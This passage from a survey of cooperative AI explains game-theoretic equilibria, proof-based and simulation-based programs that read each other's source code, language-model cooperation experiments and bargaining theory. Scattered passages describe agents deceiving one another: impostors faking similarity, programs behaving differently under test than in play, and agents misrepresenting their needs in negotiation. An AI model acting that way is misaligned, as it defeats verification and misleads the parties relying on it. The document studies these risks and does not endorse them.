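A Nash equilibrium assumes that the other agents' strategies stay fixed when one agent changes its own, so an agent that expects its copy to change too needs a different equilibrium concept. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as one in which each agent's strategy is the best one by the evidential calculation, given its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Suppose two agents each believe that both will almost certainly cooperate, with a tiny chance that both will defect. Each then expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both cooperate, as they expected, so they never test their belief that if one defected, the other would too.

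An embedded equilibrium is stricter because it requires the agents to know one another's strategies and share a standard for judging what would follow an action that nobody takes. This standard is a probability distribution over universes that preserve the real connections between the agents, such as both running the same program. Mutual cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium under a standard that treats the agents as unconnected, so whether cooperation is stable depends on the standard.

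Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, provided they know their own payoffs and see every move. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the agents need a grain of truth, but here each must give positive probability to a universe that includes itself. They also need the grain of uncertainty, and they must find the exact best response to their beliefs. If they also all start with the same beliefs about universes, their behaviour approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

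The agents' prior beliefs can decide whether they cooperate at all. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical. Each gives a probability α to facing a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy comes independently from some pool. If α is below 1/2, both begin by defecting. Every matching move makes a copy more likely, because copies always match and strangers may not. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

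α / (α + (1 − α)*m*),

where *m* is the share of the pool that would have defected *k* times in a row. Suppose α is 20%, and half the pool would have defected once, a quarter twice and an eighth three times. The probability of a copy rises to 1/3, then 1/2, then 2/3, and both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if 30% of the pool would defect forever against a defector, the probability never reaches 46%, and two identical agents defect forever. This is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

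Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity supports a large α. This argument is strongest for agents with no other information. An agent that knew a rival company had built the other player would have good reason to start with a smaller α.

The guarantees weaken further if agents do not know the payoffs or see only part of what happens. Any set of deterministic strategies, however bad, is then a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. As in the earlier matching pennies example, each agent may wrongly expect disaster if it changes its routine, and so never try. Evidential reasoning can make this worse, because an agent may take its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting Thompson sampling to their agents for future work, and warn that random experiments can permanently incapacitate an agent.

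No computer could run the ideal agents in this theory. They must also all consult the same oracle, just as agents that depend on reflective oracles do. Practical approximations would probably lack a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues do not know how much of the benefit would remain.

### Where similarity fails

A rival can fake similarity. In the repeated game above, matching moves are the only evidence of a copy, so an impostor could defect for three rounds and again in the fourth, when its victim cooperates. The impostor would get 3 in that round and the victim 0. The mismatch would expose the impostor, and the victim would defect from then on, so the victim would lose little if all rounds had equal stakes. But it could lose a great deal if the impostor waited for a round with unusually high stakes.

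Real copies can also stop behaving alike when one has more power. Suppose one copy could get 10 by exploiting the other, while the other could get only 3. The stronger copy cooperates only if it puts the probability of a match above about 91%, and the weaker copy only if it puts it above 75%. If both put it at 80%, the weaker copy cooperates and the stronger one defects, so the weaker copy was wrong to expect a match.

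Agents with different goals can still use evidential reasoning if they make decisions in similar ways. Treutlein studies this possibility for agents in parts of the universe that are too far apart to affect each other, where each agent can spend some of its resources on what the others value. Consider two kinds of agent, each with one unit of resources. Every agent spends a share *s* on the other kind's goals and the rest on its own kind's goals, and the value of this spending grows with its square root. If an agent thinks that any given distant agent is of the other kind with probability *p*, it expects that agent's spending to be worth

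(1 − *p*)√(1 − *s*) + *p*√*s*.

When *p* is 1/2, the best arrangement is for everyone to give away half, which yields 41% more than giving nothing. When *p* is 1/4, the best share to give is 10%, and the gain is only about 5%. Treutlein finds that gains in such cases fall roughly with the square of *p*, though they fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

The two kinds of agent in this example are in symmetrical positions, so the fair arrangement is obvious. In less symmetrical cases, agents who cannot communicate have to settle on the same compromise independently. Treutlein proves that any Pareto improvement on a Nash equilibrium can be an equilibrium for evidential reasoners in his model. These agents therefore have a reason to cooperate, but they still face a bargaining problem over which compromise to choose.

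Being similar in other ways does not help two agents cooperate if one of them reasons causally. A causal reasoner defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma whatever its opponent is like. An evidential reasoner that mistakes the causal reasoner for a copy of itself cooperates and gets 0. If it recognises the causal reasoner, it defects too, and both get 1. Each agent therefore needs to know how the other makes decisions, which a shared architecture or similar training may not reveal.

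Copies also share flaws, so a bug that leads one copy to misread the payoffs and defect will lead the others to do the same, and none of them can notice the error. Similarity also causes problems when a task requires agents to act differently. Two identical robots that must leave by different doors will keep choosing the same door until something distinguishes them, such as the results of separate coin tosses.

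### Telling language models that they face themselves

It is unclear how well language models recognise themselves without help. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, cite two studies from 2024 with differing results. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could tell their own writing from that of people and other models. Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answers from a list and found that they could not do so consistently. The models seemed to choose whichever answer they judged best.

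Long and Teplica avoided this difficulty by telling models who they were playing. In each of 20 rounds, two models each received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. A model got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, but if both contributed everything, each ended with 16 points instead of 10. For an evidential reasoner choosing between all and nothing, contributing gives a higher expected score if the probability that both models make the same choice is above 62.5%. A selfish model that reasoned evidentially should contribute more when it believes it is playing itself.

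The first study paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. The researchers instructed each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They told each model that its opponent was either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. The second statement was false, since the opponent was always the other model in the pair. They ran 100 games for each combination. A second study reworded the instructions, stopped reminding models of their opponent's identity every round, and did not ask for their reasoning. The table shows how a model's average contribution per round changed when it was told it was playing itself.

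| Model | Study 1, both collective | Study 1, both selfish | Study 2, both collective | Study 2, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

Evidential reasoning would predict the increase in contributions among selfish models in the first study. (One sentence in the paper reports a decrease, but its table and conclusions show an increase.) The drop among collective models is harder to explain this way, because believing that they faced themselves should have given them no reason to contribute less. The effects also shrank in the second study, and two of the four selfish models now contributed less.

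In a third study, four real copies of a model played together under identical instructions for 50 games per condition, and only the description of the opponents changed between conditions. Collective copies of Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round when they knew they were playing themselves, but selfish copies showed no significant difference. Selfish copies of Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more, while selfish copies of Llama 4 contributed significantly less. GPT-4o showed no significant differences.

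These results show that a name can change how models cooperate, but not that the models treat their own choices as evidence of what the other player will do. They rarely discussed playing themselves, although some remarked that both players had similar reasoning abilities. The repeated messages may also have made Sonnet 4 suspicious, since it complained in one game of "the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules". A model could also have contributed for an ordinary causal reason, to encourage its opponent to contribute in later rounds. Even cooperation in a single round would not prove that a model treats its choice as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent with no model of itself that cooperates with its copy because it wrongly believes that its environment imitates its moves.

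## Agents that can read each other's source code

Similarity is only indirect evidence of what another agent will do. Software agents could offer better evidence by showing each other the code that makes their decisions. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a setting in which two designers each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither designer could do better by changing only their own program.

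Mutual cooperation can be a program equilibrium. The simplest example uses a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). With the payoffs given earlier, each designer gets 2 if both submit CliqueBot. A designer who switches to any other program makes the opposing CliqueBot defect, and so gets at most 1. Even a designer who reasons causally gains nothing by switching, because the choice of program affects what the opponent does.

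This equilibrium is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that if one designer adds a comment to the code, the two programs defect against each other. The same happens if the designers write the program in different languages. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but this would help only with programs the designer had already thought of.

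### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs as statements about numbers. As long as the system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

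Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though the reason is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both searches should fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and none gave a correct argument at first. The FairBots cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove, for some statement *p*, that if *p* is provable then *p* is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove *p*.

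Let *p* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If *p* is provable, each FairBot can prove that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and *p* is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, *p* is therefore provable, so both FairBots' proof searches succeed.

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct. For the two FairBots, let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ is provable, then both FairBots cooperate." The argument then has five steps:

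1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so the system can also prove that Ψ is provable.
2. Ψ and the fact that Ψ is provable together give a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
3. Each FairBot finds this proof, so both cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if Ψ is provable, then both FairBots cooperate. But this is Ψ itself, so those steps are a proof of Ψ.
5. Ψ is therefore provable, and it follows that both FairBots cooperate.

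This whole argument can be made within the formal system, so each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for. Neither has to retrace the other's search, which avoids a regress. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots don't need matching code to cooperate. Their designers can use different programming languages or, within limits, different formal systems.

FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

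The second test needs a stronger formal system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. To prove that this search fails, PrudentBot has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds this assumption as an axiom.

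Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot by comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak. It doesn't do this, yet nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting friends. No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent. For example, a program that cooperates only with opponents it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot will defect against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues think such an opponent is unlikely to arise naturally.

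### Programs with limited time

The original FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Critch limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate. The theorem requires the proof system to prove, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. In an efficient proof system, *f*(*k*) has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the space needed to write down *k*. The theorem then guarantees that *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold, so FairBots with a high enough limit cooperate. They defect if the limit is too low for them to complete any proof. Critch extends the result to many pairs of different programs, as long as each always cooperates when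 it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate.

The programs can cooperate without certainty about each other's actions. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% if *q* is 95%.

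The time needed for the search is a bigger problem. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ possible strings of 100 characters, so no computer could try them all. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs could start with the known proof that two FairBots cooperate, and would then finish in a fraction of a second. But they acknowledge that the faster the check is, the less the two programs can differ.

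PrudentBot is harder to adapt. Barasz and colleagues expected all their programs to have limited versions, but Critch and colleagues list a limited PrudentBot as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that PrudentBot may have to prove that another program's search will fail, and proving that a search of *k* characters fails may itself take more than *k* characters.

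Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019 that needs no proofs. As Conitzer and Oesterheld describe it, the program cooperates outright with 1% probability. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has a 1% chance of ending the chain. The chain is 100 runs long on average and has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 500. It always ends with a run that cooperates outright, and each earlier run copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

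A designer who faces this program gains nothing by submitting a less cooperative one. Suppose the designer's program cooperates with probability *c*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99*c*, and the designer's expected payoff is

1 + 2(0.01 + 0.99*c*) − *c* = 1.02 + 0.98*c*.

Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always defects averages 1.02, one that cooperates half the time averages 1.51, and one that always cooperates gets 2. Unlike FairBot, Oesterheld's program can lose a little to DefectBot, averaging 0.99 instead of 1. Raising the chance of cooperating outright to 10% would shorten the average chain to 10 runs, but DefectBot would then average 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperation remains an equilibrium if this chance is at most 50%. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies a broader family of such programs, which also halt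 against each other with probability 1.

### Small changes that reverse the outcome

FairBot with a search limit defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues compare it with a program they call CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with high search limits defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot and never defects against an opponent that cooperates. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by the same reasoning as before, such a proof exists and both programs find it.

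The table shows the payoff to the program in each row when all the search limits are high.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues proved, for their own formal system, the conjecture that FairBot beats CUPOD. They showed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into CUPOD and CUPOD into FairBot, so the two must take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot must defect while CUPOD cooperates.

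Greater ability can therefore reduce cooperation. Two CUPODs with limits too low to prove anything cooperate, because neither finds a reason to defect. If their designers give them enough time to understand each other, both defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that the same could happen to institutions that cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other well. They advise such institutions to adopt policies more like FairBot's before becoming more open.

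Even experts can misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues describe one, meant to guard against exploitation, that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection, and otherwise cooperates. As an easy exercise, they asked what it does against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues showed that the program actually defects. In formal logic, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whenever the program does not cooperate, so a proof that it will defect would satisfy its test and make it defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

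### Proving that the code is real

These results all assume that each program reads the code its opponent actually runs. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of source code an artificial feature of their setting. They say their results do not yet mean that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can replace any program they might submit with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like. They prove that if both players can do this and neither randomises over programs, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. Reading an opponent's program therefore supports cooperation only if it would reveal a change in how the program acts.

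Testing a program may not show whether it will cooperate in the real game. If it can distinguish the test from the game, it can cooperate in the test and defect in the game. Oesterheld's program has the same weakness, because it relies on its opponent behaving the same way in a simulation as in real play.

A self-aware consequentialist agent would have reason to exploit any gap between the code it shows and the code that runs. Once its opponent has read the code and decided to cooperate, the agent does better by defecting. The agent could delegate its move to a short program that is easy to inspect, but the opponent would also need proof that the agent could not override it.

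Critch and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that agents who can reach a Nash equilibrium in a single game must already understand each other to some extent, since each needs a reason to expect the other to play its part. The agents could use the same understanding to reveal programs like FairBot and get better outcomes than the equilibrium gives. But forecasting cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes much more knowledge of the other agent than forecasting defection, which requires only the payoffs.

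Partial transparency may still help. Duclaux and colleagues simulated games among eight programs that received only a probability distribution over which program they faced. Each program cooperated if this distribution gave a high enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with. As the information became more accurate, the highest level of cooperation possible in equilibrium generally rose, except in narrow ranges where transparency was low. When the programs could read each other fully and the more successful ones became more common, every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. The results depend partly on which programs the researchers included. With ten programs instead of eight, 97.5% of populations became fully cooperative.

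### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

Language models can already read simple strategies fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they also scrambled every other name in the code. Models were less accurate on strategies that randomised. It is also much easier to predict how a program will respond to an opponent that always cooperates than to another program that is reading its code. Even a 12% error rate could lead to serious losses when the stakes are high.

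Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the two agents each wrote a program for either a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid. Each program received the other's code when it ran, and the agents could study the previous stage's programs before writing new ones. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

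The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not score much better than them. The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat, which relies only on past moves. The experiment therefore shows that models can write strategies that adapt to an opponent, but it is weak evidence that reading code leads to cooperation. In simulated competition among the three types of agent, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the coin game, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

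In *GENSTRAT* (2026), language models played against strategy programs written by language models, and they could sometimes see the program. The programs were easy to understand. Readers who saw only plain-language descriptions of 100 programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted the program's move in all 755 situations sampled. But these programs responded only to the visible state of the game and could not read their opponents, so the models never had to predict a program that was predicting them.

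Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked proof behind Duclaux and colleagues' results. This suggests that capable agents could find proofs about each other that people would struggle to produce by hand. However, the work took about two months and covered programs only a few lines long, and the outcomes of two pairings among the eight programs still depend on an unsolved problem in logic.

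### Choosing among cooperative outcomes

Even if two agents can read each other's code, verify that it is the code that will run, and find all the proofs they need, they still have to decide what to cooperate on. Many outcomes can be program equilibria, though the Prisoner's Dilemma makes the choice look easy because mutual cooperation is the obvious target.

For example, Alice might submit a program that defects 20% of the time and cooperates the other 80% if Bob's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. If Bob accepts these terms, Alice expects 2.2 and he expects 1.6, which is more than the 1 he would get from mutual defection. But Bob could submit a program with the same terms in his own favor. Then neither program's condition is met, so both defect and each player gets 1, even though each can read the other's program.

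Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in games with several attractive outcomes, programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot turn the original game into a coordination or bargaining problem. They offer no way to solve it.

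## Dividing the gains from agreement

Suppose agents A and B can run a shared data centre only if they agree on how to divide its 100 units of computing. A can use all 100 units, but B can use at most 50. Each agent's utility is the number of units it gets and can use. This is a bargaining problem, meaning that both agents gain from some agreement but prefer different ones. The disagreement point is what each agent gets without an agreement, which here is zero for both. On the Pareto frontier, A gets between 50 and 100 units and B gets the rest, so each extra unit for A is one fewer for B.

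### Two fair solutions

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash listed conditions, or axioms, that a fair solution to such problems should meet. The solution should lie on the Pareto frontier, and it should treat the agents alike if their positions are symmetrical. It should not depend on the scale each agent uses to measure its utility, because such scales are arbitrary. Finally, removing options that the agents would not have chosen should not change their choice, an axiom called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash proved that exactly one solution meets all four axioms. It maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point.

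If A gets *a* units and B gets the rest, the product is *a*(100 − *a*). This is largest when *a* is 50, so the Nash solution gives each agent 50 units. The last axiom explains why B's limit makes no difference. If B could use all 100 units, the agents' positions would be symmetrical and they would get 50 each. The limit rules out only divisions that give B more than 50 units, and the agents would not have chosen any of those.

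Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected that axiom in 1975. In their solution, each agent gets the same fraction of the most it could possibly gain. A could gain 100 and B could gain 50, so

*a*/100 = (100 − *a*)/50,

which gives A about 67 units and B about 33. Each gets two-thirds of what it could use.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the independence axiom with monotonicity. Under this axiom, if new options leave A's maximum unchanged but let B have at least as much as before, whatever A gets, B should not end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the agents found a way to share some of their work, so that A could get the equivalent of 100 units while B got 40. They could also reach anything between this arrangement and the even split by alternating between the two. The Nash solution would then give A 100 and B 40, because 100 × 40 is the largest product available.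 The new arrangement would leave B 10 units worse off, even though it took away none of B's options. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would raise B's share from 33 to about 43 and A's from 67 to about 86.

Both axioms are reasonable, so each agent can argue on principle for the solution it prefers. If A demands its 67 units under Kalai-Smorodinsky and B demands its 50 under Nash, the demands add up to about 117. The data centre has only 100 units, so neither agent gets anything. If each instead asks for its share under the solution that favours the other, the requests add up to 83, and they still have to decide who gets the remaining 17.

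Game theorists have also tried to settle the matter by modelling how agents haggle. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) sets out a standard model in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide a total, and each refusal shrinks that total to δ times its previous value, where δ is below 1. Let σ be the proposer's share. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets σ of the smaller total, which equals δσ of the current one. The proposer therefore offers δσ and keeps the rest, so 1 − σ = δσ and σ = 1/(1 + δ). The proposer gets 52.6% if δ is 0.9 and 50.3% if it is 0.99. As the agents become more patient, δ approaches 1 and the division approaches the Nash solution.

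This result seems to favour the Nash solution only if both agents are equally patient. If each delay reduces the value of an agreement by 1% for A and 2% for B, A gets about two-thirds. The agents must also accept the same procedure, and A has no reason to accept one that gives it 50 units if it can get 67 by holding out.

### Agreeing on what is fair

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses "normative disagreement" to mean disagreement over the principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. Its example is two people who want to go to a concert together but have different tastes.

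| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to Bach together gives the highest total, 5 instead of 4. Going to Stravinsky together gives the worse-off player the most, 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the highest product, 4.5 instead of 4 for either concert. Three sensible rules therefore lead to three different plans. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, a coin toss would satisfy any impartial rule. Impartiality also rules out some equilibria. If one gave the players 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, players following an impartial rule would never choose the second.

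The drivers in Chicken must choose among several equilibria, which is known as the equilibrium selection problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, which builds on a research agenda by Jesse Clifton, argues that even superintelligent agents could fail to solve it. A and B could try to settle by argument which solution to use, but each has about 17 units at stake in the answer, so they would face another bargaining problem. Any method of settling that dispute would also favour one side, and the paper describes the same problem recurring at every further level.

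Splitting the difference between the two solutions would give A 58 units and B 42. But if agents expect to split the difference, each gains by starting from a more extreme position. If A insisted on all 100 units and B on an even split, the midpoint would give A 75.

Capable agents might still agree by reasoning together about which axioms are correct, or at least acceptable to both, a possibility that Center on Long-Term Risk takes seriously. Treutlein thinks the most plausible and easily found solutions to bargaining problems have probably already been discovered, so the agents would have only a short list to consider. But A and B can agree on every axiom the two solutions share and still disagree about the last axiom. Center on Long-Term Risk adds that training may not favour agents willing to reason this way, and that earlier development may have fixed agents' preferences among solutions.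 An agent could avoid deadlock by accepting every offer on the Pareto frontier, but others would then offer it almost nothing.

The developers of AI agents may find it easier to agree than the agents themselves, because they know less about who will benefit. Suppose two developers choose a rule before knowing whose agent will be able to use all 100 units. Under the Nash rule, each expects 50 units. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, each has an equal chance of getting 67 or 33, which also averages 50. If they care only about the average, they have no reason to prefer either rule, but they do have a reason to pick the same one.

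If developers do not coordinate, their agents may learn different norms, as people do. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Center on Long-Term Risk cites a comparison by Henrich and colleagues (2005), in which average offers by Western university students were usually 42–48%, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

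Agents that share a norm can still fail to agree because they started with different beliefs. Equilibrium theories of games with private information usually assume a common prior, meaning that all the agents would have the same beliefs if they had the same information. Clifton calls the task of choosing one the prior selection problem. Suppose B threatens to damage A's equipment unless A hands over 20 units. If B carries out the threat, A loses 60 units and B is also worse off. A gives in only if it thinks the probability that B will do so is above 1/3. A puts the probability at 20%, but B believes A puts it at 60%. B therefore binds itself to the threat, A refuses, and B carries it out. If B had known A's real estimate, it would have expected a refusal and had no reason to make the threat.

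Agents can reasonably hold different priors, and the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI agent's prior could depend on accidents such as the random numbers used to start its training. Experience may not remove these differences, because an agent's past behaviour usually fits many theories of what it will do next.

### Testing agents with different norms

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested how normative disagreement affects simple learning agents in four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid each had one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were a repeated version of the concert game above and a modified coin game. In the modified coin game, collecting coins jointly gave the highest total payoff but benefited one player more. A norm that also valued equality would let the disadvantaged player take some coins alone.

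The researchers trained some agents with LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how the other will learn. They gave other agents an explicit norm, either to maximise the total payoff or to do so while limiting inequality, and trained them to punish opponents that broke it. They then paired some agents with partners they had trained with, and others with partners that had trained separately.

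In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents that followed the same norm did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that followed different norms did much worse. In the modified coin game, some agents punished opponents who were trying to follow a different fair norm, because they mistook this for cheating. The LOLA agents had no explicit norm, but separate training runs of the concert game settled on different outcomes, so even the same training method produced incompatible agents.

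Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable norms instead of just one. If an agent noticed that its opponent was following a different norm, it picked again at random from its set before resorting to punishment. Pairs of these agents came close to the Pareto frontier in the concert game and failed to coordinate only when their sets had no norm in common.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If A accepts both solutions for the data centre and B accepts only Nash, A gets 50 units instead of 67. Each agent therefore has a reason to accept fewer norms, which makes them less likely to have one in common. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental. Their agents also knew each other's payoffs, an advantage that real agents may lack.

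Later experiments have mostly studied language models, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 test by training such models on conflicting norms. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) introduced a benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy and proved that a simplified version has efficient equilibria that players rank differently. In one, a player takes a province that borders both its own territory and a neighbour's, and in the other, the neighbour takes it. The proof shows that the game poses a bargaining problem, but not how well models solve it.

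Language models may share a norm because they learn from similar text. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites work by Bhattacharya and colleagues that traces fairness in the models' bargaining to this initial training. It also cites Lewis and colleagues, who found that further training to maximise reward destroyed the balance between the two sides in a negotiation game. So a shared norm may not survive if developers train their agents to win.

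Current models often avoid deadlock by demanding little. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while agents that used Bayesian methods to calculate expected gains often refused them. Human participants made concessions to be fair. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) covers 160 negotiation tasks, in which models reached agreement easily but struggled to find deals that were both efficient and evenly split.

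An equal split is an obvious point for agents to settle on, but it can be wasteful. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. The agents needed different amounts for their projects but often did not ask about each other's needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally in 15.9% of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 10.7%. In the data centre, an equal split is efficient, but it would waste 20 units if B could use only 30.

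### Private information

So far, A and B have known each other's needs. If A did not know that B could use only 50 units, B could claim to need all 100 and get 50 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, instead of 33. The Nash solution also rewards lying. If A persuaded B that it could get 20 units elsewhere, the product to maximise would be (*a* − 20)(100 − *a*), and A's share would rise from 50 to 60. A cautious agent can also gain by hiding its caution. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* gives an example in which one agent's utility grows with the square root of its share, so it dislikes gambling, while the other's grows in proportion to its share. The cautious agent gets a third under Nash and 38% under Kalai-Smorodinsky, but it would get half under either if it could convince the other that it was indifferent to risk.

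The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders fight, given that fighting destroys value they could have shared. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore at least as good for both as war. The width of this range is the sum of the two sides' costs, so an acceptable deal exists whenever war is costly, provided that the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling. If the prize is indivisible, the parties can still reach a deal by having one pay the other or by drawing lots. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

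If both sides are optimistic about winning, the range of divisions they would both accept can be empty. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts its own chance at 0.6. A now expects 0.7 from war and will not accept less. B expects 0.5 and will not give A more than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. In general, the range is empty whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the total cost of fighting. Here the estimates add up to 1.4, which is above the limit of 1.2.

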